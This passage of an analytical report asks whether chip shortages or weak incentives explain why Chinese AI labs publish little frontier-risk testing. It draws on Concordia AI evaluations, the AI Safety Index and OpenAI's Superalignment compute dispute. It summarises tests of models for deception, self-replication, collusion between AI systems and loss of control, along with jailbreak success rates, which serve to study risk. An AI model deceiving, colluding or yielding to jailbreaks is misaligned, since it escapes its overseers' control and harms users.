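The word "systemic" in the title suggests that European regulation may have been a motive. European law uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's AI Office had invited Concordia AI to a workshop on what it should require of outside evaluators. DeepSeek has not explained why it commissioned the work, but if European rules were part of the reason, incentives helped produce tests that had been missing.

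### Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and CAICT

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, tests models for dangers that the national standard leaves out. In 2025, it published a framework with Concordia AI. For each danger, the framework sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is unacceptable.

Its first round of tests, in July 2025, covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updated the work in February and added ways to reduce the risks.

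Concordia AI regularly compares the risks of frontier AI models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which covered models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere. Concordia gives each model a risk index based on its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards.

Over the preceding year, the index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while the index for GPT and Claude models stayed low. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently. The three Chinese families therefore improved while the export controls were in force, though from a poor starting point.

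Concordia AI's later headlines are mixed. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

Concordia AI does not train leading models or own a large cluster. If it can test models from 15 developers for these dangers every few months, a lab with thousands of chips could do the same for one model.

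State bodies also do some of this testing, though they care more about content. CAICT, the Beijing institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of R1's written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk.

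According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most coding models were poorly protected against use in cyberattacks.

Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led safety benchmark begun in July 2026 covers data leaks and hallucinations. Official attention may be widening, however. According to a September 2026 Concordia AI headline, China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

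### Would more compute change what labs test?

Chinese labs run the content tests that the state requires but publish little about biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks. Either weak incentives or a shortage of chips could explain this, because a lab that wanted to do both kinds of testing but had too few chips would also keep the compulsory tests and drop the rest. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how much compute the missing tests would need.

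A defender of the compute explanation can argue that frontier-risk tests, unlike content tests, are expensive. The table compares the two kinds of test, using the costs worked out earlier and Z.ai's $216 million in yearly spending on R&D compute.

| Work | Compute cost | Share of Z.ai's R&D compute | Does the national standard call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 content questions | $70 | Under 0.0001% | Yes, though fewer questions are enough |
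| 10,000 harmful biology or cyber questions with 30 jailbreaks | $600 | 0.0003% | No |
| 1,000 hacking tasks on ten versions of a model | $100,000 | 0.05% | No |
| Filtering 15 trillion tokens of training data | Up to about $160,000 | 0.07% | Yes |
| 100 loss-of-control scenarios, 3,000 attempts each | $300,000 | 0.14% | No |
| Fine-tuning a model to find the worst it can do | $1 million to $10 million | 0.5 to 4.6% | No |

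The defender is right that a thorough set of hacking tests takes far more compute than the content questions, over a thousand times as much. But it would still have taken only 0.05% of what Z.ai spent in a year when it had far less money than it does now, and possibly less than filtering training data to meet the standard. The argument that tests are too expensive holds only for the very largest ones, such as worst-case fine-tuning.

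The jailbreak results are the hardest to explain by a shortage of compute. The standard sets a pass mark for refusing a sample of plainly objectionable questions but none for resisting adversarial attacks, which it only asks labs to monitor for. A lab that worked only to this standard could easily end up with a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refuses blunt requests but complies under adversarial attack. American models also refuse blunt requests, though no such law requires it, so the standard may not be why V4 Pro refuses them.

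Data filtering also weakens the argument that safety work takes too much compute. A lab that follows the standard already passes every document through a filter, often with a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Adding biology terms like those O'Brien and colleagues used would take almost no compute, and only the documents that matched would need a second check. The lab would still need biologists to choose the terms, and it could not tell whether the filter worked until it trained its next base model.

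Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says several people argued that American limits on compute can undermine safety by leaving labs with less for testing and evaluation. This makes the absence of public complaints from the labs less significant. But the speakers are anonymous and had an interest in seeing the controls relaxed, and the report does not name a test that any lab cancelled. Asia Society also found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than as a research priority of their own.

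Shortages of skill and fear of publicity could produce the same pattern as weak incentives, and more chips would not change either. Chinese internet companies have for decades employed people who know what the CAC objects to, which is the expertise a content test requires, but a biology test requires biologists who understand weapons. A lab might also run a biology test and not disclose it, because a bad result could bring restrictions at home or abroad.

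The CAC could largely settle whether compute or incentives are the main obstacle by adding a minimum score for resisting jailbreaks to the registration tests. If compute is the obstacle, the smaller labs would struggle to reach that score or would have to delay their models. If the obstacle is incentives, most labs would pass within a few months on the chips they already have.

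## Whether labs with more compute do more safety work

AI labs differ enormously in how much compute they have, so comparing them is a rough test of whether compute scarcity causes the safety shortfall. If it does, labs with more compute should do more safety work, at least until they have enough compute for all the safety work they think is worth doing.

### How the AI Safety Index is made

The Future of Life Institute published the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July. It covers five American-owned companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and France's Mistral. It does not cover the Chinese companies Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance.

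The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders
- **Current harms:** scores on public safety benchmarks, privacy, real incidents and military use
- **Safety frameworks:** written rules for identifying and handling severe risks
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling much more capable systems
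- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing:** openness about models, risks and lobbying

The evidence came from public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. Grades ranged from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then across the six domains. Its scorecard gives OpenAI a C overall but its text gives a C+, so the numerical scores are safer to rely on than the letter grades.

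### Scores beside compute

The table lists these results alongside Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each American lab was using at the end of 2025, with 90% ranges. The last column gives the institute's count of published research relevant to extreme risks, which builds on a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman.

| Lab | Compute (H100e) | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
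|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 2.28 | C+ | C | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 2.01 | C+ | C | 40 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 46 |
| Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | 9 |
| xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 0.65 | D- | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | About 20,000 in May 2026 | 0.47 | F | D- | 0 |
| Z.ai | About 11,000 in the year to June 2025 | 0.88 | F | C- | 0 |
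| Alibaba Cloud | Unknown | 0.87 | F | C- | 4 |
| Mistral | Unknown | 0.33 | F | F | 0 |

Labs with more compute tend to score higher. Among the seven labs with a compute figure, the rank correlation between compute and overall score is 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 2% of the time.

This correlation gives some support to the compute explanation, but other differences between the labs could also produce it. The labs with the most chips also have the most money and the most safety staff. Z.ai told the institute that its safety centre has "10+" technical staff, while OpenAI lists eight areas of safety research with their own teams or projects. American labs also face state laws, such as California's SB 53, that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

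### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Labs with similar amounts of compute have published very different numbers of safety papers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic had the equivalent of about 209,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024, xAI had 203,000 and Meta's AI lab had 248,000. Over the following year, Anthropic published 20 safety papers, Meta published one and xAI published none. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had nearly twice as much compute as Anthropic and each published nine.

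Meta's figure is very uncertain, ranging from 124,000 to 480,000, but the figures for Anthropic and xAI are firmer. Compute can hardly explain why Anthropic published 20 papers and xAI published none. Anthropic began as a safety research company and hired people for that work.

Anthropic also outscored OpenAI with less compute. At the end of 2025 it had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI by Epoch's central estimates, and it reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, compared with OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But the two got the same grade on testing, and the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead there because OpenAI tests for a broader set of risks.

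xAI is the hardest case for the compute explanation. It had about 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek and 55 times as much as Z.ai, yet it failed, with a lower score than Z.ai's. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

In May 2026 xAI's parent company, SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 280,000 H100e, or 14 times DeepSeek's total. Anthropic also rented part of the larger Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. xAI still had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, so a lack of chips does not explain any gaps in its safety testing.

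However, xAI's overall score makes its testing look worse than it was. It scored below Z.ai partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. In risk assessment, the part of the index most relevant to the shortfall in testing, xAI did slightly better than the three Chinese labs, which have far less compute. It got a D- because it had published results for Grok 4.1 on tests of biology, chemistry and hacking, while all three Chinese labs got an F.

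More compute has not reliably raised the same labs' scores over time either. The five American labs' compute grew by a factor of three to six during 2025. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 indexes, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and the other two stayed the same. The institute had added indicators for incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades. But the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, and a shortage of chips doesn't explain that change. In some cases, the labs made a pause depend on what competitors did.

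### Mistral and the Chinese labs

Mistral came last, although it is French and can buy any chip it can afford. The institute looked for tests of dangerous capabilities in the documents for each lab's leading model. For biological and chemical risks and for hacking, it recorded "Not Mentioned" for Mistral Large 3, as it did for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max.

Export controls are therefore not necessary for a lab to publish this little. Compute scarcity might be, because Mistral is much smaller than the American leaders and may be short of money for compute. Epoch has not estimated how much compute Mistral has. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That objection is partly valid for safeguards around a model, but it doesn't justify leaving out tests of what the model can do.

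Within China, Alibaba and Z.ai have almost the same overall score, at 0.87 and 0.88, although Alibaba was seeking about $10 billion for AI infrastructure in September 2026, about 46 times what Z.ai had disclosed for a year of R&D compute. Alibaba did publish four safety papers while Z.ai published none, and the reviewers praised Alibaba's openness about signs of misaligned behaviour in its models. It is unknown how much of Alibaba's compute the Qwen team gets, so the two labs may be closer in compute than their parent companies' finances suggest.

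Z.ai's technical report for GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the risks of Claude Opus 4.7, but Z.ai presented its score as a measure of capability, and the institute gave it no credit for risk assessment. Z.ai had already run the test, which would cost about $1,500 at a million tokens per task and $1 per million tokens. To turn the result into a risk assessment, it needed someone to work out what an attacker could do with such a model and decide what safeguards the model required.

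DeepSeek scored about half as much as Z.ai despite having more compute by the available figures. Its score does not reflect Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, which came out five months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### OpenAI's Superalignment pledge

The best-documented case of safety work competing with other work for compute occurred at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

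The team never received close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It received a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed each quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned them down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

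One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew, relaying a New Yorker investigation, reports that the team got about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That share would still be on schedule under the last of the three readings.

In November 2023 the team's co-leader Ilya Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute then got worse because it had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problem had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and the other co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that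 "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that. Its pledge covered only 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If it had secured about 100,000 H100e by then, the pledge would have come to 20,000, roughly as much as DeepSeek had in total in May 2026. By the end of 2025, 20,000 H100e would have been just over 1% of OpenAI's compute, so the pledge would have become steadily easier to keep.

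This supports the compute explanation, since it suggests that safety work loses out when researchers compete for chips. But the lab is not subject to export controls, and its compute nearly quadrupled in the year it disbanded the team. The team lost out even as the lab gained chips, and there is no obvious reason why more chips would lead to a different result at DeepSeek.

The case also concerns research on controlling future systems, which is different from the testing that Chinese labs are missing. If the team had 1 to 2% of 103,000 H100e, its compute was worth about $18 million to $36 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. That is more than the total cost of the safety training and testing priced earlier, even if the training were attempted ten times at full scale. Research on future systems can use almost any amount of compute, whereas testing a finished model can use only so much. After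 the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing the models it was building. Two years later the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so testing did well there even though long-term safety research had lost its compute.

### Disclosure, missing surveys and hidden budgets

Nine companies are too few for the correlation to be strong evidence, especially since two have no compute figure. The scores also depend heavily on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it, and that it has to take official reports as true.

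The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. If answering were unrelated to the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Z.ai used the survey to describe emergency drills, monitoring of its internal models and a safety team, while Alibaba received the same questions and did not respond. Answering the survey could easily account for all of Z.ai's 0.01 lead.

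The reviewers may also be biased. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Such a bias could lower every company's score without changing the ranking much. The institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain to avoid marking Chinese firms down for working under a different legal system. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

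The compute totals have a different weakness because nobody outside the labs knows how much each team receives. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers. Epoch had to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and uses such as advertising, so its ranges for those two are wide. A safety team at a small lab could have more chips than one at a large lab, as OpenAI's history suggests.

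The index also includes no lab with very little compute and an excellent safety record. Such a lab would be the strongest evidence against the compute explanation. xAI shows that a lab can neglect safety despite having plenty of chips, but this leaves open whether a lab with very few can do safety work well.

### When scarcity tips the decision

Scarce compute and weak incentives may reduce safety testing more together than either would alone. Suppose a year of thorough testing requires C dollars of compute, and the lab values the results at V, counting any customers won, fines avoided or harm prevented. Let λ be the value of the other work the lab gives up for each dollar of compute it spends on testing. The lab runs the tests only if V is greater than λ × C.

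When chips are easy to buy, λ is close to 1 because a lab can buy more when it needs them. When it can't, every chip-hour it uses is taken from its most valuable remaining projects, and λ rises. The table is based on the assumptions that testing costs $3 million and that a severe shortage raises λ from 1 to 3.

| Value of the tests to the lab | Chips easy to buy: gives up $3 million of other work | Severe shortage: gives up $9 million of other work |
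|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Tests | Tests |
| $5 million | Tests | Does not test |
| $1 million | Does not test | Does not test |

A shortage changes the decision only for the lab in the middle row, which cares a little about safety. Its small testing budget drops to zero, and both explanations are then correct, because the lab would test if it had either more chips or stronger reasons to.

More chips would restore testing only in the middle row. A legal requirement that made the tests worth $20 million to every lab would restore it in both the middle and bottom rows, with or without a shortage.

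xAI seems to belong in the bottom row, given how much compute its parent rents out. Z.ai is a plausible candidate for the middle. It signed the Seoul commitments and answered the survey, so it has some interest in its reputation for safety, and in 2025 it had little compute to spare. DeepSeek may have been there too, but by November 2026 it had paid for Concordia AI's assessment despite its shortage of chips, so it evidently valued that work more than the compute it displaced.

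A compute shortage can explain only why labs skip expensive safety work. A test of 10,000 harmful questions with 30 jailbreaks costs about $600. Even if a shortage made each dollar of compute a hundred times as valuable, running the test would displace $60,000 of other work. A lab that skips it at that price places very little value on the result. A shortage could, however, prevent worst-case fine-tuning, which costs $1 million or more.

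### What the November 2026 rule could reveal

The US rule on overseas rentals will change some labs' compute much more than others', so their safety work can be compared over time. Moonshot and Z.ai depend heavily on rented chips, while DeepSeek buys more of its own and Mistral is not subject to the rule. The effects should be clearest after 17 February 2027, when existing hosts will need licences.

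Safety testing could suffer as labs use their remaining chips to finish delayed models. It could also improve, because a lab that releases a major model once a year instead of twice has more time to test each one.

Counting published results will not detect a decline. SemiAnalysis found launch-day safety results for only nine of 857 Chinese models, and a figure that low has almost no room to fall. Outside tests of the models themselves would be more sensitive, provided the testers use attacks of similar strength each time. The estimate would be:

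effect of the rule = change at labs that rely on overseas rental − change at other labs

Suppose jailbreaks succeed 60% of the time at both groups of labs before the rule. A year later, they succeed 70% of the time at Moonshot and Z.ai and 50% of the time at the others. The estimated effect is 10 − (−10) = 20 percentage points, which would suggest that tighter supply had reduced safety work. If the rate at Moonshot and Z.ai had fallen to 40%, with the others still at 50%, the estimate would be −10 points, and the extra time would be the likelier explanation. With so few labs, a policy change at one of them could produce either result. The estimate would also depend on how the tests were run.

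To show whether time or compute limits its safety testing, a lab would need to publish the date of each test, the model version, the number of attempts, the token limit and any changes it made in response. A lab short of compute would probably keep its tests but run them with fewer attempts and lower token limits, or finish them after launch. A lab that used a delay well would test the version it was about to release several times, making fixes between rounds. If the gap between releases doubled and testing remained as limited as before, neither time nor compute would have been the main obstacle.

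Totals for safety testing need to be reported both per model and per year, because a lab that releases half as many models and tests each twice as much makes its models safer at launch without increasing its yearly spending on tests.
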